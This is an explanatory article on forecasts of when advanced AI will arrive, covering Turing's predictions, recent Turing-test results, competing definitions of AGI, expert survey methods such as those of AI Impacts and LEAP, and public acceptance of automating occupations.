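# Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and whether people will welcome it

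## Two questions about advanced AI and the terms they need

Forecasts of when machines will match human thinking are about as old as the electronic computer. One of the earliest is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) predicted what machines would be able to do by about 2000 and what people would by then be willing to say about them. Today, researchers, companies and forecasting panels publish dates for the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), while pollsters ask the public whether it wants AI to arrive at all. Some people hold that these are not separate subjects, and that asking *when* also asks *whether*. That claim can mean several things, and Turing's two predictions are a good starting point for distinguishing them.

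### Turing's two predictions

The performance prediction concerned a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The machine tries to cause a wrong answer, while the person tries to help the interrogator. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of answering correctly after five minutes. A machine could meet this standard without being indistinguishable from a person, since random guessing would be right only 50% of the time.

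Two sentences later, Turing makes the opinion prediction. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, but expected that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed. People could then speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Turing did not derive this from the performance prediction, and *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) also treats them as two predictions.

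Either prediction could come true without the other. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) describes the "AI effect", the habit of thinking that a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, and then deciding that it never did. People with this habit could watch machines win the game every day and still contradict anyone who called it thinking. The opposite tendency is the "ELIZA effect", named after a simple scripted chatbot of the 1960s in which many users saw intelligence. If enough people reacted that way, talk of thinking machines could become common even while a careful interrogator could still identify every machine.

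Turing described both tendencies in a 1948 report, which Gonçalves quotes. He remarked that playing chess against a machine feels like facing something alive, and that we rarely see intelligence in behaviour we can explain. Gonçalves takes this as a reason for Turing's choice of average interrogators. Experts would explain the machine's behaviour away, whereas a machine that passed with ordinary judges would show that public perception had shifted. This reading ties the two predictions together more closely than Turing's own wording does, and perhaps too closely, because a judge who mistakes a machine for a person doesn't know it is a machine and so has not agreed that machines think.

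The performance prediction had not come true by its date. Fairly simple questioning was enough to reveal that programs in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, were not human, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. One of them, PC Therapist, had fooled half its judges in 1991, but the trial was too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, eventually met the 70% mark. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment in which nearly 500 participants each chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was human. Some of the models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to adopt a particular human character and style. Turing's prediction concerns how often participants judge correctly, which is 100% minus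 the percentage of times they chose the machine.

| System | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Even without a persona, the two stronger models came in under Turing's ceiling. ELIZA missed it by only seven points, which suggests the ceiling was modest. In a smaller Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges gave the right final answer in 17 of 36 games (47%), also below the ceiling, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

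*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) concludes that claims of a pass are premature. Its experiment followed Turing's instructions more closely than earlier ones had, and only one participant misidentified the machine. But the machine was GPT-4, which is older than the models that passed, and its successor GPT-4o also did badly in San Diego. The results are therefore easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. By the terms of Turing's 1950 prediction, machines passed about 25 years late.

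They also used far more storage than Turing allowed for. Turing assumed a capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits and would have been surprised if the game needed more. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training. Even if each parameter took only one binary digit to store, the model would need about four hundred times Turing's figure.

The opinion prediction is harder to score. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, splits it into two parts. In Rapaport's view, the use of words has changed, since people now talk to these systems, take advice from them and treat them as playing the part of a human expert, but general educated opinion has not yet changed to match. This is a scholar's reading of the debate, not a measurement. A survey is the obvious way to measure opinion, and the right way to test a prediction about what people will say. Turing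 called it "absurd" to settle the question of whether machines can think by Gallup poll, but he was objecting to letting a poll decide what "think" means.

Turing also gave a later date for a harder test, which popular accounts often leave out. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts a 1952 BBC radio discussion in which Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Within two years, he had named roughly 2000 for one milestone and 2052 or later for another. The two forecasts need not conflict, because fooling three average people in ten for five minutes is much easier than surviving unrestricted questioning. A forecast date therefore carries very little information unless the milestone is also given.

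### Dread as a reason for doubt

Turing answered nine objections to thinking machines, and one of them, the "heads in the sand" objection, shows how attitudes can influence expectations. It holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful," so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. Turing thought that few people put it so openly but that it affects most who consider the matter at all, because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected intellectuals to feel it most, since they place the highest value on the power of thinking. He did not try to refute the objection and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

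The argument is bad, since the awfulness of an outcome is no evidence against it. Turing may well be right that dread makes people doubt machines can think, though he offered no data. Some reactions to the 1952 broadcast fit this explanation. According to IEEE Spectrum, one listener called thinking "the God-given prerogative of man", and Turing had linked the popularity of theological objections to the same wish for human superiority. Still, a listener can hold that view from sincere religious conviction and feel no dread. If attitudes do affect expectations, someone who longs for thinking machines, or has money in them, may also expect them too soon.

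The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the fears behind the objection, which are that humans would lose their best reason for feeling special and that machines might supplant or even dominate them. These fears do not show that machines cannot think, but someone who took them seriously might see them as a reason to give up trying to build such machines. In Turing's version, fear affects only what people believe about the future. If fear leads people to stop building, it also changes the future, and a forecaster who ignored it would get the date wrong.

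### Probabilities, medians and conditional forecasts

Turing gave a date but no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether Turing thought the year 2000 nearly certain or only a fair bet. The 70% in the performance prediction is the score that interrogators must not exceed, not Turing's confidence in the prediction. Turing did provide some arithmetic with the date. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years would produce roughly the 10<sup>9</sup> digits that the game might need, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Turing hoped for a quicker method, and proposed building a simple machine and teaching it like a child.

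An *AI timeline* usually means a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. The best are probabilistic forecasts, which spread probabilities over years. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The *median forecast* is the year when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which is 2040 in this example.

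This forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive after 2040, or never, as it is to arrive by then, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2040. The median also doesn't show how wide the spread is. A second forecaster might say 2% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 98% by 2050. Both forecasters have the same median, but the first sees five times the chance of arrival by 2030, a difference that would matter to a government deciding what to prepare for. A forecaster who thinks the milestone will probably never arrive has no median year.

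The usual figure for a group is the median of its members' median forecasts. If five people's medians are 2030, 2032, 2045, 2090 and never, the group's median is 2045. This figure doesn't show that one of the five expects the milestone never to arrive.

A *conditional forecast* holds only if some stated assumption does, such as "no deliberate slowdown". Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of the milestone by 2040 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and 20% if somebody does. To get an overall forecast one also needs the chance of a slowdown. If that is 30%, then

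P(by 2040) = 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48.

The conditional median falls before 2040 and the unconditional one after it. A newspaper that prints the 60% without the "if" has therefore changed the forecast. The 30% used in the calculation is itself a forecast about voters, governments and companies, so making it takes more than knowledge of computing.

Forecasts of advanced AI often use two terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ enough that forecasters have to say which one they are using. *Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, though some surveys use the term more loosely for AI that replaces most workers. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than, like AGI, by what it can do, so whether a system qualifies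 depends partly on whether people use it. A society could in principle build AGI and never use it outside the laboratory, or be transformed by narrower systems that nobody would call AGI.

### Four readings of "asking when also asks whether"

The slogan sounds like a single claim, but at least four claims share the wording, and they need different kinds of support.

On the *definitional* reading, AI has not fully arrived until people accept it, whether by using it, letting others use it, or agreeing that it is real AI. People can accept AI in this sense without liking it. Turing's opinion prediction has this form because it gives a date for a change in people. Rapaport comes close to this view when he argues that whether we take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". How far the reading holds depends on which definition of arrival a forecaster has chosen.

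On the *causal* reading, the milestone is purely technical, but public reaction affects when it is reached. Protest could lead to laws that slow development, or enthusiasm could attract money that speeds it up. In a 1951 talk, Turing predicted "great opposition" to building intelligent machines, partly from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Forecasts could also affect the date. Turing defended publishing conjectures because they suggest useful lines of research, so a published forecast might help bring about the milestone it predicts. The causal claim is empirical and comes in degrees. It would be true whether opposition delayed a milestone by a month or by twenty years.

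On a third reading, the *presuppositional* one, someone who asks "When will AGI arrive?" assumes without saying so that it will, much as someone who asks "When are you moving out?" assumes that you are. A person who thinks that AGI is impossible, or that nobody should build it, has no good way to answer with a year. The wording therefore matters a good deal, since "by what year, if ever?" allows the answer "never" and "in what year?" does not.

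The final reading is *normative* and holds that people ought to be asked. AI arrives because particular people build it, though forecasters can talk as if it were coming regardless, and those who will live with the results may have a right to a say. No forecast or poll can establish this, because it is a claim about what people owe one another. It also doesn't depend on the causal reading, since someone might think that public opinion has no effect on when AI arrives and consider that unjust.

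Evidence for one reading may not support the others. For example, evidence that a law delayed a system would support the causal claim, but it would not show that acceptance belongs in the definition of AGI or that the public had any right to the delay.

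## What counts as AI having arrived

Whether people must accept AI before it counts as having arrived depends on what a forecaster means by "arrival." *Capability* arrives when AI can do the work in question, *deployment* when people use AI for that work, and *recognition* when people agree that AI has passed the milestone. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give very different dates. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also separates the time until an AI system has some particular ability from the time until AI changes the physical world, until humans drop out of AI research, and until human decisions can no longer affect the outcome.

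### One system, three dates

Suppose that in 2028 an AI can find disease in medical scans as reliably as a good radiologist. Regulators then have to approve it, insurers decide who pays for its mistakes, and hospitals reorganise their staff, so most hospitals don't let it issue reports without a radiologist checking them until 2036. Doctors and patients keep calling it a tool until 2041, when most of them agree that it does a radiologist's job. Someone who foresaw all of this in 2026 could answer "When will AI replace radiologists?" with 2028, 2036 or 2041.

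Capability, deployment and recognition can come in a different order. A hospital that can't recruit radiologists might deploy a system that is worse than a radiologist, so deployment would come before capability. People can recognize AI far too early because they read understanding into simple programs (the ELIZA effect), or never recognize it because they stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it (the AI effect).

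The capability date also depends on whether "the work" means a single task or the whole job. In a 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *#494*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease, and that studying scans is a related task but not the same thing. An AI might read every scan perfectly and still be unable to work out with a surgeon what to do about a doubtful one. AI could therefore master the task years before it could do the whole job, even if everyone were eager to use it.

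An AI could become able to do a juror's job without ever being used as one. Even if it weighed evidence more accurately than any twelve people, defendants might still want other people to judge them, and lawmakers would have to change the rules on who can serve. If part of a juror's value lies in being a fellow citizen, an AI would lack that value however accurate it was.

### Definitions that leave acceptance out

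*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the best-known survey of AI researchers, asked 2,778 of them in 2023 about several milestones, including *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted onto a jury, and added, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

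These instructions deliberately exclude public acceptance from the question. HLMI could arrive on the same day even if every country permanently banned machine jurors. For 39 narrower tasks in the survey, Grace and colleagues also excluded the wishes of AI companies. Respondents were to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to.

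Acceptance could still affect the date by affecting research. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". A world war would presumably count as one, but it is less clear whether a popular law against training large AI systems would. Two respondents who expected such a law could therefore reasonably give different years.

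Respondents may also have considered whether people would accept AI, despite the instructions. The survey asked some of them about *full automation of labor*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This question had the same jury exception and the same instruction about adoption as the HLMI question. Occupations are largely made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the forecast for occupations was about 70 years later than the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the HLMI question mentioned disruption, and that respondents considered several specific occupations before answering about all of them.

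*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers another possible explanation. Respondents may have pictured a world in which machines are better at everything but people still work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood. If so, part of the 70 years is a forecast of what people will accept, which the instructions told respondents to ignore. The review also says they may not have thought about the questions carefully, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

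The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely given up the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these three, among others:

- An *Automated Coder* can replace the entire coding staff of a company that is trying to build AGI.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can fully automate AI research and development.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

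In a later update, the AI Futures Project described the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the researcher milestone similarly, as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

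This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 units of research a year with the world's best researchers and no AI, 110 with AI alone, and 180 with both. It would rather lose the people than the AI, so it has reached the milestone, but firing them would reduce its output by 70 units a year. A company could therefore pass the test and still have good reason to keep hiring researchers. Passing the test doesn't show that human researchers are "obsolete", as the 2025 description calls them at this point.

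The group counts a system as Top-Expert-Dominating AI if it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States after being sent back to the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Using the present day as the baseline stops the standard from rising as people learn to work with better AI. All of these definitions consider only whether employers would hypothetically be willing to use the AI, not whether patients, voters or regulators would accept it.

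### Announcements, votes and profits

Other definitions give people outside the laboratory some part in deciding when AI has arrived. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the title of a much-quoted question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets four requirements:

- The system passes a Turing test that the site's administrators consider well designed.
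- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent.
- It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a test by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and averages at least 90% across subjects.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a test of programming, with its top answer.

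The Turing test and the model car task each require only one demonstration, so nobody has to use the system for anything. But if a laboratory kept such a system secret, the question in the title would remain open. 80,000 Hours finds the test both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so the model car task could delay the date until long after AI can do remote work. But the test doesn't require long projects or new scientific insight, so a system might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

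The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. Its definition of AGI, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

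The cost limit alone can put this milestone and HLMI years apart. If a person charges $100 for a task, the AI can cost $500 under LEAP's definition but must cost less than $100 under HLMI's. LEAP's definition also excludes physical work and allows for failure on one task in ten, whereas HLMI covers every task. A footnote in the same publication says instead that AI must beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a field is much harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile, so forecasters who used the footnote's definition should give later dates.

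LEAP asks when more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, so the forecast concerns recognition as well as capability. A panellist who answers 2040 may expect the capability in 2035 followed by five years of argument, or the capability in 2040 with immediate agreement. Five years of argument is plausible, because checking whether AI meets the definition would mean comparing it with strong professionals in every non-physical occupation.

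Company definitions of AGI can depend even more on outsiders. Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, covers several. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2023 contract with its investor Microsoft reportedly used a financial test instead, defining AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An AI that matched every human expert would fail that test if customers refused to pay for it or competitors drove its price to almost nothing, while a narrow but very popular product might pass. Under this definition, asking when AGI will arrive includes asking whether people will accept it, at least as buyers.

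| Definition | Could the milestone arrive in secret? | Could it arrive with nobody using the AI? | Whose judgement or choices matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes | Yes | Nobody's |
| Metaculus | No, the title requires an announcement | Yes, after demonstrations | The site's administrators |
| LEAP | No, the AI must be on sale | In principle | A majority of the panel |
| Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher | Yes | In principle | An AI company's, hypothetically |
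| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Yes | Yes | Nobody's |
| $100 billion in profits | Hardly | Only if someone estimates the profits beforehand | Customers' |

### Claims that AGI is already here

In March 2026 Huang made headlines by saying "I think we've achieved AGI." He was answering the podcast host Lex Fridman, who had proposed that AI would count as AGI if it could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and had asked whether this might happen within five to twenty years. Huang replied that it was possible now, adding that Fridman had not said the business must stay worth $1 billion "forever".

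The claim did have a definition, though the short version that spread left it out. Kahn points out that few AI researchers would accept that definition, since a business might succeed without the broad range of human abilities that most definitions of AGI require. Later in the same interview, Huang considered a harder target and put the odds of 100,000 current AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

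Earlier claims were vaguer. In 2023 Microsoft researchers described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "still flawed, still limited". In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and at about the same time he told an interviewer that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". If the term has no settled meaning, it's hard to tell what OpenAI was confident it could build.

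Kahn also describes attempts to replace these impressions with measurements. Hendrycks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues divide intelligence into ten domains and compare AI with a well-educated adult. By their measure GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. A 2026 proposal from Google DeepMind also uses ten abilities, but compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, and requires AI to match the median person on all of them. AGI therefore arrives only when a system's weakest ability reaches that level. A model that outdoes most people at mathematics but can't retain what it learned last month would not be AGI. In March 2026, while Huang's remark was circulating, Kahn judged that the best models still fell short of both standards.

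Some forecasts do not define what they predict. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, appeared on 8 October 2026 with nine forecasts for the following year, listed in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Eight describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. The ninth reads in full "AGI 2027."

The State of AI Report says a forecast must be able to be "wrong on time", and this one at least names a year. But the report grades its own forecasts, and will have to decide afterwards what this one meant. Huang, using Fridman's definition, would already count it as correct, while under LEAP's definition it could be wrong even if AI improved enormously in 2027. A similar problem arose in 2025, when the report predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery. In 2026 it graded that forecast as partly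 right, because people did not broadly agree on how significant the reported discoveries were. The word "meaningful" had made the result depend on recognition as well as capability.

### Use by the public and use inside laboratories

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the dates when AI gains new capabilities matter less than people suppose. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the slower adoption of those products by people and institutions. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, once they had redesigned their factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view,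 the eight years between capability and deployment in the radiology example would be unsurprising, and forecasters who name a year for AGI are predicting the stage that changes ordinary life least.

One reply is that AI can speed up AI research without waiting for the public to accept it or for institutions to reorganise. A laboratory can use a new model on its own code before releasing it, so in this kind of work deployment seems to follow capability almost at once. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate in late 2026. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

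The estimate covers a single company doing the work it knows best, so it's weak evidence about how fast hospitals or courts will change. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it and still be right about the wider economy. The main disagreement is over how far AI can improve without learning from use in the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for real-world experience slows development as well as adoption, and give self-driving cars as an example. Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work. If Mowshowitz is right, capability could get many years ahead of deployment, because laboratories would speed up while everyone else adopted AI no faster than before.

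However, laboratories need the public's tolerance because their models run in data centres, which need land and electricity. People who never have to decide whether to use an AI researcher may still get to vote on the data centres it runs in. In the United States, opposition to data centres became a campaign issue in 2026 and some critics won primary elections, according to the State of AI Report.

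### Work that people would keep for humans

Slow adoption may only mean that people are waiting for AI to improve or for institutions to catch up, which is different from refusing AI however good it becomes. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) surveyed American adults to try to separate these two kinds of resistance, using quotas to match the sample to the census.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the survey had 2,357 participants and covered 940 occupations. Each person rated ten occupations chosen at random, which gave 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. In *Morally Repugnant AI?*, Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) explain that participants read an official description of each job and answered whether, given current capabilities, AI should assist the workers or fully automate their core tasks.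 They then imagined AI that outperformed humans at those tasks for much less money, and answered again. The second scenario is close to the HLMI standard applied to one occupation at a time, except that participants had to consider adoption, which Grace and colleagues told researchers to ignore.

With current AI, a majority of raters supported automation in 30.0% of occupations (95% confidence interval 27.1% to 33.0%). With the imagined, more capable AI, this rose to 58.3% (55.1% to 61.5%). Much of the resistance therefore depends on how well AI performs. The public would even hand over some jobs before AI is ready to do them, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute gives cashiers and conveyor operators as examples.

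Friis and Riley used seven statements to identify objections of principle, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." They averaged participants' answers to give each occupation a score from 1 to 7. They classed an occupation as morally off-limits if the whole 95% confidence interval of its average lay above 4, the neutral midpoint. About 12% of the 940 occupations (roughly 113) qualified, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

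The 12% understates how much work the public might refuse to hand over to AI. Even with the imagined AI, 41.7% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. The off-limits class accounts for at most 12 percentage points of that, so at least about 30% of occupations lacked majority support without a clear moral objection. Some raters may have doubted that AI could ever be that good, or worried about the workers, and better AI might not win them over either. The 12% also depends partly on the size of the survey. With only about 25 raters per job, the confidence intervals are wide, and a larger sample with the same averages would move some jobs out of the uncertain middle, in either direction.

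Participants were also answering questions about an imagined future, with nothing at stake. A parent who calls automated childcare repugnant in a survey might reconsider if it were safe and cost a tenth as much as a nursery. In any case, employers will decide whether to automate most jobs, and they can do so even where the public would prefer a human.

Occupations may be too coarse a unit as well. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they used AI for and why, and found that people were willing to use it for some parts of their jobs but not others. One academic was happy for AI to find the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because then it "wouldn't be my contribution". Someone like this might answer yes or no to a question about automating lecturers, depending on which part of the job came to mind.

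A newer experiment includes AI judges, whose work is close to a juror's. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered a trial that randomly assigns participants to consider either AI judges or autonomous weapons, under different forms of governance. Participants state the smallest improvement that would win their support, and a donation task with real incentives checks their answers. If many people name a threshold for AI judges, AI could eventually improve enough to be used in court. If they refuse at any level of improvement, a forecast of when AI will be able to judge cases can't be used to predict when it will be allowed to.

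## Dates from surveys and forecasting panels

Many of the best-known dates for AI milestones come from asking a large number of people and combining their answers into one. Some choices about how to combine the answers can move the date by decades.

### Turning many answers into one date

Grace and colleagues published their methods and data, so their 2023 survey is a good example of how these surveys are done. They began with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for most of them, reached about 18,500, and got 2,778 replies (15%).

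A survey's date will be wrong if the people who reply think differently from the people who don't, even if the researchers do everything else carefully. Someone who worries about AGI might be more likely to open an email about it, for example, so Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague. They also offered $50 to raise the response rate. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, so it is reassuring that people with a special interest in the subject didn't dominate the sample. But nobody knows what the 85% who didn't reply would have answered.

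Respondents then randomly received one of two kinds of question. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

The two groups gave very different answers. In the raw data, which Adamczewski (2024) re-examined in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, people who supplied years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. People who supplied probabilities gave a median of only 30% at 20 years, and 50% at 40 years. After Grace and colleagues turned the answers into curves, the two groups were still a factor of two apart, at 17 and 34 years. The headline date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups, whose separate answers were about 2040 and about 2057.

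Nobody knows which way of asking produces better forecasts. But even the later of the two groups' forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years Grace and colleagues got from both groups combined in 2022. The effect of wording is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the date itself than to doubt that researchers had moved it earlier.

The next step is to fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, to estimate what they think about the years in between. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, and Adamczewski found that some of the fitted curves were far from people's answers. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.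 Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points and found that the group's date hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The last step is to combine the curves. For each calendar year, Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probability that the milestone would have arrived by then, and they reported the year when this average reached 50%. That year can differ from the median of everyone's median years. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. In Adamczewski's figures, the average answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations is about 784,000 years.

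Suppose three people give a milestone a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 30%, 95% and 99% chance by 2100. The mean is 35% for 2040 and about 75% for 2100, while the median is 10% and 95%. One optimist pulls the mean above the median in the early years, and one sceptic pulls it below the median in the later years. Adamczewski found this pattern throughout the survey and used the median, though with very low confidence that it is the better choice.

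The narrow band around the published curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of expert opinion. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave a 1% to 60% chance of full automation by 2048.

### Researchers' dates since 2012

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential early survey in 2012 and 2013. They got 170 replies from four groups, including people who had attended AI conferences and some of the field's most-cited authors. The typical respondent's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell between 2040 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys set a harder standard for HLMI, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

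AI Impacts, the research group behind the Grace surveys, has asked about the harder milestone four times. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarised them the following month.

| Survey | 50% chance of automating all tasks (HLMI) | 50% chance of automating all occupations | Gap |
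|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in just over a year, during which ChatGPT was released. Grace and colleagues had also widened the survey from two conferences to six venues, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the new sample doesn't explain the change.

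The expected dates for 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, less than the HLMI date did. Respondents already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, of the 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later expected dates than they did then. The new HLMI date may therefore reflect a changed general impression of AI more than a fresh look at what it could do.

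The 2024 survey had a response rate of only 10%, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies. According to Portfolio, the team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team uses to find participants. These researchers are the most likely to have seen unreleased models, and a higher response rate wouldn't bring in those who had stopped publishing.

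The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to explain. Small differences in the instructions may account for part of it, and respondents may also have imagined jobs that people would keep for humans. Curve-fitting and averaging didn't create the gap, because it also appears in the raw answers. In Adamczewski's figures, respondents who supplied years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of automating all tasks, and 70 years for all occupations.

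The order of the questions may have contributed to the later dates for occupations. Respondents had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated before they gave a date for all occupations, while those asked about tasks didn't have to name the hardest task. Thinking of a very difficult case first probably leads people to give a later date.

Respondents were also sharply divided about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of answers near 0% and another near 100%. Perhaps some respondents considered what machines could do and others what society would allow, but the same split would appear if some doubted that machines could ever do certain jobs.

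Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same one and combines the answers, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also checked 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the later date, for occupations.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

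The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel in which many of the same people are questioned repeatedly. Its members include *superforecasters*, people selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave a year for this, assuming it would happen.

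The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 0.8 gives rough overall probabilities:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
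| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

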